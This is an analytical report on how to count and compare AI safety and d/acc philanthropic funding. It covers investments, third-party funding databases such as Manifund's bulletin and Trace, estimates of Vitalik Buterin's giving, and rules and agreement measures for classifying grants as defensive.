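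The expected loss is the closest measure of what the investor gives up, but it depends on chances that outsiders cannot observe and the investor can only guess. If the chance of a $30 million return were 25 percent instead of 10, and the chance of failure were 45 percent, the average return would be $10.5 million. The investor would then expect a small profit, so the investment would contain no gift. Waiting for returns also increases the expected loss. If the returns in the original example arrived after five years, and the investor could have earned 7 percent a year elsewhere, the expected $6 million would be worth about $4.3 million today, and the expected loss would be $5.7 million.

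Coefficient plans to give its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so its investments have to be counted differently. If Coefficient made the $10 million investment in the example, the expected-loss method would count $4 million as support for the chip company and the remaining $6 million as a gift to fight malaria. Counting the whole $10 million as AI safety money is less exact, but it doesn't require guessing about the company's future.

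This choice could matter a good deal because Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If they came to $300 million, with the same chances of success as in the example, full counting would add $300 million to Coefficient's AI total, while the expected-loss method would add $120 million. The $180 million difference is far larger than any yearly figure available for d/acc giving. Manifund notes that Coefficient still expects to support projects mainly through grants.

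The most practical way to compare donations is to count an investment in full if the investor gives away the return and exclude it if the investor keeps the return. Investments that stay on an investor's books, including those of Macroscopic, Halcyon and Entrepreneur First, can go on a separate line.

This rule may exclude more d/acc funding than effective altruist funding. Owocki wants d/acc to draw on venture capital as well as philanthropy, because a company that detects deepfakes, for example, might become worth billions of dollars and need no donations. But counting such investments as d/acc giving would mean counting every investor in cybersecurity, including those who have never heard of d/acc and only expect to make money.

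## Databases and estimates compiled by third parties

Most funders publish only their own grants, so calculating a total for the field requires combining many sources. Manifund maintains the two most current compilations, its AI Safety Funder Bulletin and a database called Trace. Both are much more useful for tracking giving by effective altruist funders than by d/acc donors.

### The Funder Bulletin

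Manifund profiles 13 funders in the 1 November 2026 edition of its bulletin and lists their giving in one table. It wrote the bulletin for people seeking a grant, a place to donate or a job in grantmaking, and it describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information. For funders that support several causes, it tries to count only their giving to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
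|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Forecast by a staff member |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a deleted hiring page |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Recommendations in the main round |
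| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers) | – | About $10 million | Multiyear commitment, spread out |
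| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Money its predecessor had left |
| **Sum** | **About $566 million** | **About $1,852 million** | |

The 2025 column mostly records past giving. The 2026 column adds up several kinds of figures, of which only SFF's comes from a finished list of recommendations.

The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors for AI safety work in Asia and Europe. In an August job advertisement, it said that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. It also said in the advertisement that it aimed to grant $100 million in 2027. Astralis may therefore use "mobilize" for raising money as well as granting it, and some of the $100 million in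 the table may not reach recipients until later.

Longview's figure has changed the most. In August, Manifund expected Longview to give $350 million in 2026. A running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at year-end to $266 million in June, and Manifund doubled the $177 million increase to cover a full year. By November, Manifund had switched to $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. If the running total was accurate, Longview had nearly reached that target by June. But if Longview had added some older grants to the total late, doubling the increase would have greatly overstated its giving.

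The sum of the 2026 column rose only slightly between the two editions, from $1,793 million to $1,852 million, because larger changes happened to largely offset each other. Manifund cut Longview's figure by $150 million, added $110 million for Astralis and Beckers's fund, and raised its figures for six other funders by $99 million in all.

### Why the sums are not totals for the field

Manifund's table leaves out several funders that appear elsewhere in the bulletin. The chip company NVIDIA has committed computing time, which it values at $250 million over five years, to AI safety and security research in Britain. At $50 million a year, that commitment would rank above Lightcone Commons. The training-data company Mercor has committed $5 million, and an American government programme called AI Forge offers awards of about $1.5 million each. The table also leaves out AI companies' spending on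 their own safety teams.

The table also omits the Future of Life Institute. Manifund mentions eight grants worth $7.08 million from the institute's 2025 page, but the institute's audited accounts show $26.7 million in grants to charitable organizations that year. Adding only the $7.08 million to the table would leave out almost three quarters of the institute's grantmaking.

The blank cells make growth look larger than it is. The 2026 sum is 3.3 times the 2025 sum, but Astralis and Beckers's foundation have no 2025 figure even though both made grants before 2026. Without these two funders, the ratio is 3.1. Some of the remaining increase comes from comparing past grants with ambitions, such as Macroscopic's stated maximum.

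Manifund warns that some money may appear in more than one row but thinks this should not substantially change the overall picture. The overlaps that are easy to identify support this:

- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.
- Manifund counts up to $2.8 million of the closed Long-Term Future Fund's money under both Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund.
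- Coefficient may have paid for some or all of BlueDot's $11 million.

Together these overlaps come to at most $16.6 million. An error of that size would be less than 1 percent of the 2026 sum, but more than the $7 million to $15 million a year that Buterin's 2026 allocation would provide.

Other overlaps are harder to measure. Lightcone Commons launched with a tentative list of contributions totaling about $24 million, and it now expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. It has not published who supplied the other $21 million, some of which could come from donors whose money is already counted in another row.

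The sums also include money from the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which are neither d/acc-aligned nor effective-altruist funders. Together they account for $270 million of the money expected for 2026.

None of the table's 13 rows belongs to a d/acc-aligned donor. Buterin and Balvi appear neither in the table nor among the funders Manifund chose to exclude. The table does include SFF and Macroscopic, which are funded by crypto wealth, and Manifund excluded another such funder, the Navigation Fund.

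Buterin is most likely missing because he publishes no total for AI safety and much of his giving goes to other fields. Size is probably not the reason, since a yearly share of his allocation would be similar to the figures for BlueDot and Beckers's fund. His lack of an application process probably isn't either, since Astralis also doesn't take unsolicited requests. The missing row should not count as zero.

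### Trace

Trace lists individual grants, so users can look up what one organization has received or what one donor has funded. According to its August 2026 launch post, *Announcing Trace*, the database began with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. By November it covered $3.5 billion in over 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders.

These totals cover many years, so they cannot be compared with the bulletin's yearly columns. The growth since August is too large to come from ordinary small grants. The total rose by $700 million as about 400 records were added, or $1.75 million per new record, compared with an average of about $620,000 per record at launch. Manifund may have added some very large grants, raised its estimates for existing funders, or both.

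Automated programs regularly collect most of the data. Manifund lists 25 sources on Trace's source page, though two were only planned as of August. They include funders' grant lists, American tax returns, the archived website of the FTX Future Fund, and an older database, the Donations List Website, whose creator warns that its data are preliminary. AI systems assign most of the cause labels, which Manifund says may be wrong. The database also covers animal welfare and other causes, but only because some of its sources do.

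Trace has to match duplicate records because its sources overlap. For example, Tallinn's own list and SFF's list both include grants from him. Manifund has published the code, so outsiders can check how Trace matches the records.

When a funder does not report its grants, Manifund enters its own estimate of the total in Trace and labels it as an estimate. This makes Trace more complete, but its overall total combines recorded grants with estimates.

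### An estimate with few grants behind it

An estimate can add a lot to what is known about the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which does not publish yearly totals. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to make quick grants where timing matters. The fund says it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants.

Trace has 49 records for the fund, worth $47 million, and Manifund notes that individual grants make up only 9 percent of that money. The fund's account on Manifund's platform shows 45 grants in 2025 and 2026, worth $4.5 million, which is close to that 9 percent. The other $43 million may therefore come from about four records, perhaps one estimate for each year since 2023.

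| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants on Manifund's platform | $1.75 million | $2.77 million by November |
| Trace, including estimates | $15 million | $25 million |
| Funder Bulletin, November | About $15 million | $40 million |

Trace and the bulletin agree for 2025 but differ by $15 million for 2026, even though Manifund publishes both. The bulletin's figure comes from private communications, so it may reflect newer information. Its earlier figure for the fund, from August, was $10 million, apparently the $30 million raised divided by three years.

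The higher estimates are possible. Grants on Manifund averaged about $100,000. If the fund has made exactly 150 grants, the 105 made outside Manifund would have to average about $405,000 to reach Trace's total, but larger grants could easily go through other channels. The fund also supports the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, which does not publish how much each backer gave.

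Excluding estimates, Trace shows less than $3 million for this fund in 2026, while the bulletin gives $40 million. The lower figure is certainly incomplete. The choice of source makes little difference for a funder as large as Coefficient, but the $37 million gap is more than double the top of the yearly range for Buterin's allocation.

### Buterin's gifts in recipients' records

Trace's August source list has feeds for the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute and Tallinn, but none for Buterin, Balvi or Kanro. A gift from Buterin could still enter the database through a tax return or "recipient disclosures", which are organizations' statements about who funds them.

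One such statement is *Top Contributors*, a list published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. The list, last updated in April 2026, credits Buterin with $5,411,216 and McCaleb with $773,137. This is good evidence that both men gave, since MIRI received the money. But the amounts are lifetime totals that include matching funds their gifts helped secure, and the list does not show when the gifts were made.

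MIRI puts donors in its "recent" group if at least $500 of their support came in the past five years. Buterin could therefore be in that group because of a large gift in 2021, a small one in 2026, or many in between. The record doesn't support a yearly figure calculated by dividing his total by five.

Recipients also leave out donors who do not wish to be named. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million, almost three times Buterin's total. The gift counts as crypto-derived under the wealth rule, but nobody can apply the purpose rule without knowing who the donor is.

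### McAleese's overview of earlier funding

Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, which he updated in January 2025, was a common starting point before Trace. He downloaded grant databases from Open Philanthropy and other funders, selected grants aimed at risks from advanced AI, and added them up by year. He left out work on problems such as bias, privacy and job losses.

McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. He put SFF at about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund at $4.3 million, based on his estimate that about two thirds of its grants concerned AI safety.

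About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, including $3.1 million in 2023. McAleese subtracted those payments from Open Philanthropy's total so that his chart counts the money once, as spending by the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund's bulletin warns about this kind of overlap but does not subtract it.

He also roughly estimated safety spending at four AI companies: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Conjecture. He multiplied the likely size of each safety team by twice the average salary, to allow for computing, offices and other costs. The total was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This was not far below Open Philanthropy's giving, and a count of donations alone would exclude it.

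McAleese's figures are now far out of date. Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 exceeds the $336 million he counted for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017. It is almost eight times his 2023 figure, though part of that increase may come from a broader definition. Coefficient's total for technical work was $157 million in 2025, a little over three times his 2023 figure. The true growth is probably between these two multiples, because McAleese included some training and general support, not only research. The $1 billion Coefficient expects for 2026 would be about 22 times his 2023 figure.

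His way of smoothing the data would also hide some of this growth. Large multiyear grants, such as $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, made Open Philanthropy's annual totals jump around. McAleese used a moving average that gave the latest year a weight of 0.4 and the previous average a weight of 0.6. Suppose someone starts with his $46 million for 2023 and adds Coefficient's own totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025:

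- The average for 2024 is 0.4 × $168 million + 0.6 × $46 million = about $95 million.
- The average for 2025 is 0.4 × $351 million + 0.6 × $95 million = about $197 million.

The smoothed figure for 2025 is little more than half the actual commitments, because a moving average lags badly when giving doubles every year. The method suits a funder whose giving fluctuates around a steady level.

McAleese left Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute out of his chart. One reader commented that the institute could increase the field's funding by half if it gave away 10 percent of the gift, about $50 million, each year. In 2025 the institute granted roughly half that amount. Coefficient had grown so much by then that the institute's grants equalled less than 8 percent of its commitments.

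McAleese also left out Longview, which McAleese considered small and thought got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Commenters pointed out the same gap in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), another compilation of effective altruist grants. Leaving out Longview matters much more now, because it is the second-largest funder for 2025 in Manifund's table.

### An untraceable estimate of Buterin's giving

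Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* (2026) puts Buterin's AI safety giving at $5 million to $15 million a year, or about 5 to 10 percent of the field's funding. Elsewhere, the page puts the figure at $15 million or more. It has no footnotes or outside links to show where either number came from.

The wiki's separate page on Buterin does not solve the problem. Longterm Wiki's *Vitalik Buterin (Funder)* (2026) repeats the figure of at least $15 million a year and ends with seven general sources, but does not connect any of them to that number. Apart from the Future of Life Institute gift, it lists three relevant items:

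- at least $5 million for MIRI since 2017, or about $0.6 million a year
- at least $3 million for various AI safety researchers and organizations since 2022, or about $0.75 million a year
- at least $5 million a year for AI safety through Balvi

Together these come to about $6.4 million a year, less than half of $15 million. Most of the $6.4 million comes from the Balvi figure, but the page names no Balvi grant for AI safety. The Balvi grants it does name are mainly for air disinfection, Covid tests and other biosecurity work.

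One of the MIRI entries also looks wrong. Longterm Wiki lists a $2.4 million gift from Buterin in 2017, and McAleese lists a $4 million gift in 2021. The two would total $6.4 million, a million more than MIRI credits to Buterin over its whole history.

Language models wrote the entire wiki. Its creator describes it as an early experiment and warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may be a guess by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The creator also suggests using another language model to search and summarize the wiki, but that model could repeat a guess to readers without the warning.

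The same tables appear at a second web address, also under the title *Longtermist Funders*. One page copied the other or both came from the same file, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

Longterm Wiki's other figures give little reason to trust its estimate for Buterin. It puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at $65 million a year, less than a fifth of what Coefficient committed in 2025. The wiki estimates Buterin's giving at $5 million to $15 million, or 5 to 10 percent of the field's funding. Even if that dollar range were right, correcting the Coefficient figure alone would reduce his share to between 1 and 4 percent.

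The range's similarity to the $7 million to $15 million a year from Buterin's January 2026 allocation is probably a coincidence. The wiki's editor last changed both pages on 3 February, four days after Buterin announced the allocation, but neither page mentions it. The ranges also measure different things, since the allocation is not only for AI safety. For 2026, the allocation is the better starting point because Buterin announced it himself.

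## Deciding which grants are defensive

The grant rule sorts money by what it buys, so it needs a test for what counts as defensive. An air filter is easy to classify, but much of the money for AI safety pays for things that are harder to classify, such as research on the inner workings of AI models, campaigns for new laws, or the running costs of an organization with several programmes. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $65 million to biosecurity and $157 million to technical AI safety. Counting both as defensive would give $222 million, more than three times the figure for biosecurity alone.

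An analyst can classify a grant by its domain of defence, the type of technology it supports, its effect on the balance between attack and defence, or the funder's own label.

### Domains of defence

In his 2023 essay, Buterin divided defensive technology into four domains. Two concern the physical world: large-scale defence, such as infrastructure that keeps working during a war, and defence against disease. The other two, cyber defence and info defence, concern information and differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Protecting a cryptocurrency wallet is cyber defence because almost everyone agrees that someone who hacks into it is in the wrong. People disagree more about which posts are misleading, so fact-checking is info defence.

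Under this test, a grant is defensive if its work falls into one of the four domains. That is easy to decide for technologies Buterin named, such as air disinfection, testing wastewater for germs, and secure chips in phones. Other technologies fit less clearly. He admitted that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" when he described tools that help well-meaning people reach agreement as a form of defence. In 2025 he added a "survive vs thrive" axis to his chart and linked defence to technologies with much wider uses, such as solar power and brain-computer interfaces. Counting all of these would give a much larger total.

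In *d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) divided the domains differently and proposed five: information, biological, coordination, infrastructure and democratic defence. A new voting method fits easily into Owocki's scheme but only loosely into Buterin's.

The domains also cover only half of d/acc. Buterin wanted technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities. A grant can fund technology that favours defence but also gives those authorities more power, so an analyst should record the two effects separately.

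### Types of technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) offered more precise categories in *Differential technology development*. They argued that governments, companies and philanthropists can reduce a risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. It may help to delay technologies that increase the risk and speed up three kinds that reduce it: defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Their model was climate policy, which has brought in low-emission technologies sooner than they would otherwise have arrived. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), kept the categories but renamed the approach.

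Cars illustrate the difference between the three kinds. A crash barrier is defensive because it protects people from cars without changing the cars. Better brakes are a safety technology because they make the car itself less dangerous. A train is a substitute because it offers a similar benefit with less risk. For AI, better security for a hospital's computers would be defensive, research that makes a model less likely to deceive its users would be a safety technology, and a specialized drug-design program might be a substitute for a more general and dangerous system.

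The distinction between defence and safety affects the dollar totals most, because much of the technical research that effective altruist funders support is meant to make AI models themselves safer. Buterin blurred this distinction by calling d/acc a "re-branding" of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. If d/acc includes everything that differential technology development does, it also includes safety and substitute technologies. Almost every AI safety grant would then count as defensive, and the category would be of little use for comparing the two groups of donors.

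Policy work raises a different problem because a law is not a technology in the usual sense. In a forum post, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and his co-authors saw merit in a broader definition that would include methods and the design of institutions. A campaign for better safety inspections could qualify under that definition.

### The balance between attack and defence

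A grant might also count as defensive if it makes attacking harder relative to defending. One measure of this, from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 1/3. A grant that raised the attacker's cost to $6 million without changing the defender's spending would lower the ratio to 1/6 and so favour defence.

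The same technology can favour attack at one level of investment and defence at another. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated this with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a system has *N* vulnerabilities, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender independently finds and fixes *D*. The attacker can expect to have this many usable vulnerabilities:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

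With 10 vulnerabilities in total, the results depend on who gets better at finding them.

| Change | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Usable vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Both sides improve | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both sides improve further | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Both sides find everything | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the defender improves | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Only the attacker improves | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |

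When attackers and defenders both get better bug-finding tools, the attackers benefit at first, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. As the tools improve further and defenders find most of the flaws, attackers have fewer left to exploit. A grant for a public bug-finding tool could therefore favour either side, depending on how good existing tools are and who uses the new one.

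The long-run advantage for defence also depends on companies investing in security, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. If they don't, a tool meant for defence could leave them worse off, as in the last row of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about software that detects vulnerabilities, and describes its effects on the balance between attack and defence as sometimes unpredictable.

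An analyst needs to specify the conflict before applying this test. Garfinkel and Dafoe defined the balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so a grant that favours the defender against one attacker may favour a different attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use the term for several outcomes, including how much damage an attack causes and how difficult it is to carry out. It recommends pushing the balance further towards defence whichever side currently has the advantage. An analyst who classifies grants this way needs to estimate only the direction of change, which is easier than estimating the overall balance.

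Even whether a grant favours offence or defence can be hard to measure. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists factors that affect the balance but leaves developing measurable indicators to future research. Owocki notes that when a defence works, nobody can observe the harm it prevented.

### The funder's own label

Labels are the easiest evidence to use because funders have already assigned them, but funders create categories to organize their work, not to identify defensive technology. Good Ventures lists a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, ultraviolet light that can disinfect air, under "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness". The same list includes the $2.17 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy, which is labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". An analyst could therefore record the Global Shield grant as either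 biosecurity or AI risk, depending on whether they used the list's heading or the grant's own label.

Many grants have even less informative descriptions. SFF's 2025 list gives the purpose of almost every grant as "general support". The OpenAI Foundation uses the label "AI resilience" for work that ranges from air cleaning to AI's effects on young people.

### The same grants under each test

The table applies the four tests to eight kinds of grant.

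| Grant | Domain of defence | Type of technology | Balance | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC study | Disease | Defensive | Favours defence | Biosecurity |
| Pathogen monitoring | Disease | Defensive | Favours defence | Biosecurity |
| Secure chips | Cyber | Defensive or safety | Usually favours defence | Varies |
| Encrypted messaging | Cyber | Defensive | Depends on the conflict | Privacy or freedom |
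| Interpretability research | None | Safety | Unclear | AI safety |
| Security of model weights | Cyber | Defensive or safety | Favours defence against theft | AI security |
| Policy advocacy | Usually none | None, on a narrow definition | Depends on the policy | AI risk or biosecurity |
| General support for a mixed organization | Several | Mixed | Mixed | The organization's main cause |

Only the Pretoria far-UVC study and pathogen monitoring clearly count as defensive under all four tests. The study received $754,525 in February 2025. In the same month, Good Ventures awarded $3.43 million to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for signs of new outbreaks in genetic material from sources such as wastewater. Cleaner air and earlier warnings protect people against both natural and engineered diseases, and give an attacker little help.

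A **secure chip** that keeps a phone safe when the rest of the phone has been hacked is defensive under every test except possibly the label. Buterin also described a chip that would let large-scale AI hardware keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every device at once, so the three bodies could not single out one company. This chip would be a safety technology because it would restrain AI directly, and it would give central bodies considerable power. A grant described only as "secure hardware" could be for either kind of chip.

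Whether **encrypted messaging** counts as defensive depends on whom the analyst treats as the attacker. Encryption protects a dissident whose government is trying to read their messages, but it also helps criminals who are planning an attack on the public. Owocki uses this example to argue against assuming that all privacy technology does more good than harm. Buterin's gifts to Session and SimpleX Chat count as defensive under his own domains, but the balance test gives no single answer for them.

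**Interpretability research** tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs, for example by tracing the internal calculations behind a false statement. Developers could use it to find and correct dangerous behaviour, but they might also use it to build more capable models. Interpretability does not fit any of Buterin's four domains. In 2023 he separately discussed research on making AI follow human intentions, and said it lacked economic incentives. But if an AI system counts as the attacker, interpretability could help detect an attack before it starts. Under that reading, a large amount of technical AI safety funding would be reclassified as defensive.

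**Security of model weights** protects the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Preventing theft is ordinary cyber defence, but it also keeps a powerful technology in the hands of one company. A grant for this work is therefore defensive, but it doesn't meet Buterin's wish to spread power more widely.

Grants for **policy advocacy** can strengthen defence without paying for any technology. Buterin proposed making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over that equipment and causes a catastrophe. He called the rule "very d/acc friendly" because it would give every owner a reason to improve security. A campaign for that law might protect more people than a small technical grant. A campaign to limit who may develop AI would have a different aim, even if both grants were labelled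 "AI policy".

**General support for a mixed organization** cannot fit entirely into one category. Good Ventures gave SecureBio $4 million in general support in November 2024, separate from its later grant for pathogen monitoring. SecureBio also receives charitable money on behalf of SecureDNA, whose screening of DNA orders works by controlling access to dangerous material. The $4 million is almost certainly for biosecurity, but the grant's title does not show how much pays for tools that anyone could use and how much pays for access controls.

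The type of technology is the best main test, because it separates protection against AI from efforts to make AI itself safer. The balance test is most useful for technologies that attackers could also use. Labels can help an analyst make a first list, but better evidence should decide the final category when it is available.

### What SFF's cause breakdown measures

SFF's grants show that sorting grants by cause is very different from sorting them by whether they are defensive. An outside analyst reviewed the websites of 89 organizations with recommended grants in 2025 and assigned each organization to one or two causes. The analyst considered only work from the previous two years, partly because several organizations had recently switched to AI.

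Because some organizations worked on more than one cause, the analyst calculated a minimum and a maximum amount of funding for each cause. The minimum counted only grants to organizations that worked mainly or entirely on that cause. The maximum also counted the full grants to organizations that worked on that cause and one other. The best guess was the average of the two amounts.

| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Best guess | Share of money |
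|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | Under 1% |
| Other work | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million | 6% |

Taking the average has the same effect as splitting each mixed grant equally between its two causes. Only about $2.5 million, or 7 percent of the money, went to mixed organizations, so a different split would not change the overall result much. The analyst's judgement about which organizations were mixed matters more.

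The biosecurity minimum, $2.254 million, is the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for SecureBio and SecureDNA. Both are strong candidates for defensive grants, but the 7 percent share does not measure how much of the round was defensive, because the AI category could also include information security. The breakdown does not separate information security from policy groups and research on the models themselves.

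### What SFF's tracks mean

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) Freedom Track sounds closer to d/acc than a cause such as AI does. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life. SFF created the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024 because evaluators who need a political consensus might neglect values associated with the left or the right.

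The tracks differ mainly in their evaluators. SFF chose people who strongly supported each value, but applicants to any track were eligible for money from all three. The amounts differed greatly from SFF's plans in both 2025 and 2026.

| Evaluators | Planned, 2025 | Recommended, 2025 | Planned, 2026 | Recommended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $15.0 million | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
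| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $14.0 million | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| Synthetic Mean | – | $3.6 million | – | $10.4 million |

The 2025 figures and the 2026 plans come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund reports the 2026 results. The Synthetic Mean is a simulated evaluator whose recommendations average all the human evaluators' judgements, so its money doesn't belong to any one track.

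The Freedom Track's evaluators accounted for almost half of the money in 2026, compared with a planned share of about 14 percent. The actual share reflects both the donors' trust in these evaluators and the projects the evaluators favoured.

The Freedom Track is also a poor guide to defensive work. In 2025 its evaluators recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, almost all of the institute's grant. They recommended nothing for SecureBio and only $77,000 for SecureDNA, about half of one percent of their total recommendations. An analyst who used the track to find defensive technology would miss nearly all the biosecurity money in the round.

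Applicants' own choices are not much more informative. They could flag an application for freedom, fairness, both or neither, and SFF published the totals for 2025:

- $18.9 million for applications flagged for neither value
- $10.7 million for applications flagged for both
- $3.6 million for applications flagged for fairness only
- $1.1 million for applications flagged for freedom only

The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $14.0 million. At most $11.8 million of that could have gone to applications flagged for freedom, so at least $2.2 million went to applications without that flag. Applicants also had a reason to choose both flags, because this could attract more attention from specialist evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions had become less meaningful.

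Treating the track as a statement of purpose would move $31.2 million into the d/acc column for 2026, more than twice the highest yearly value of Buterin's allocation. That would be an error, because neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz has said that d/acc is the purpose of that money.

### Writing rules for classifying grants

A more reliable count starts with written rules, which the researchers should agree on before they see the totals. Otherwise they may change a definition, perhaps without noticing, because it gives a surprising result. A workable set of rules might be:

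1. Classify the purpose of the grant. Use the recipient's main work only if the grant is for general support or has no description.
2. Count a grant as defensive if it mainly helps people withstand an attack, accident or disease without changing the technology that causes the danger.
3. Record safety technology, substitute technology and policy work in separate categories.
4. For a technology with both protective and harmful uses, name the likely attacker, the likely defender and who will have access to it.
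5. Record separately whether the work spreads power or relies on a central authority.
6. Mark a grant as unclear if the public record does not contain enough information.

Naming the attacker follows Owocki's suggestion to begin an evaluation by asking which specific threat a technology addresses and how likely and severe that threat is. Owocki would also ask whether ordinary people can afford and use the technology. This matters for protection as well as fairness, because many defences work well only when many people adopt them.

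Two people should then classify the grants without discussing them and, where possible, without seeing the donors' names. Someone who knows that a grant came from Buterin may be more likely to call it defensive, which would bias the comparison toward the expected result.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of grants that both coders put in the same category. It can be misleading because two coders would agree on some grants by chance. **Cohen's kappa** adjusts for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

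κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two coders classify 100 grants as follows.

| | Coder B: defensive | Coder B: not defensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: defensive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: not defensive | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 grants, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. By chance, they would both choose "defensive" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5 percent of the time and both choose "not defensive" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5 percent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

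Kappa's adjustment for chance agreement is larger when defensive grants are rare, as they probably are in a list of AI safety grants. Suppose two coders agree that 2 of 100 grants are defensive and 90 are not, and each marks 4 grants as defensive that the other does not. They agree on 92 percent of the grants, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 89 percent, so kappa is only 0.29. Despite the high overall agreement, they agree on just 2 of the 10 grants that either of them called defensive.

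The disagreements are often more useful than the kappa score because they show which rules are unclear. If most of them concern secure hardware, the researchers can write a clearer rule for chips and reclassify those grants. They should report the kappa from before they discussed their disagreements, since agreement after discussion does not show that the original rules were clear.

### Splitting grants and counting dollars

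Coders can split a mixed grant between categories. If an organization spends 60 percent of its budget on defensive work, $2.4 million of a $4 million general-support grant would count as defensive. When the budget is not public, coders can count roughly half the grant as defensive and report a range from zero to the full amount. Even a good budget breakdown only approximates how the grant will be used, because the money may pay for work that differs from the organization's existing programmes.

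Ten grants on Good Ventures' biosecurity list from September 2024 to March 2025, worth about $23.3 million in total, show how much these choices matter.

| What the title describes | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology: the far-UVC study and the Nucleic Acid Observatory | 2 | $4.2 million |
| General support or no clear activity: SecureBio, Blueprint Biosecurity, the MIT Media Lab and Brown University's Pandemic Center | 4 | $5.6 million |
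| Policy, advocacy, fellowships or conferences: the Council on Strategic Risks, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, Global Shield and the Science History Institute | 4 | $13.6 million |

The funder labels nine of the ten grants, and 91 percent of the money, as biosecurity. If only defensive technology counts, the share of the money is between 18 and 42 percent, depending on how much of the unclear group qualifies. The Council on Strategic Risks' grant was $6.53 million, more than the two clearest technology grants combined, so misclassifying it would cause a larger dollar error than misclassifying both of them.

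The same problem is much larger in Coefficient's recent AI giving. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, the alignment research organization, is about 212 times the size of the grant for the Pretoria study. Resolution's work belongs mainly under safety technology. If a coder mistakenly called it defensive, correctly classifying 200 small air-cleaning grants would not make up for the error.

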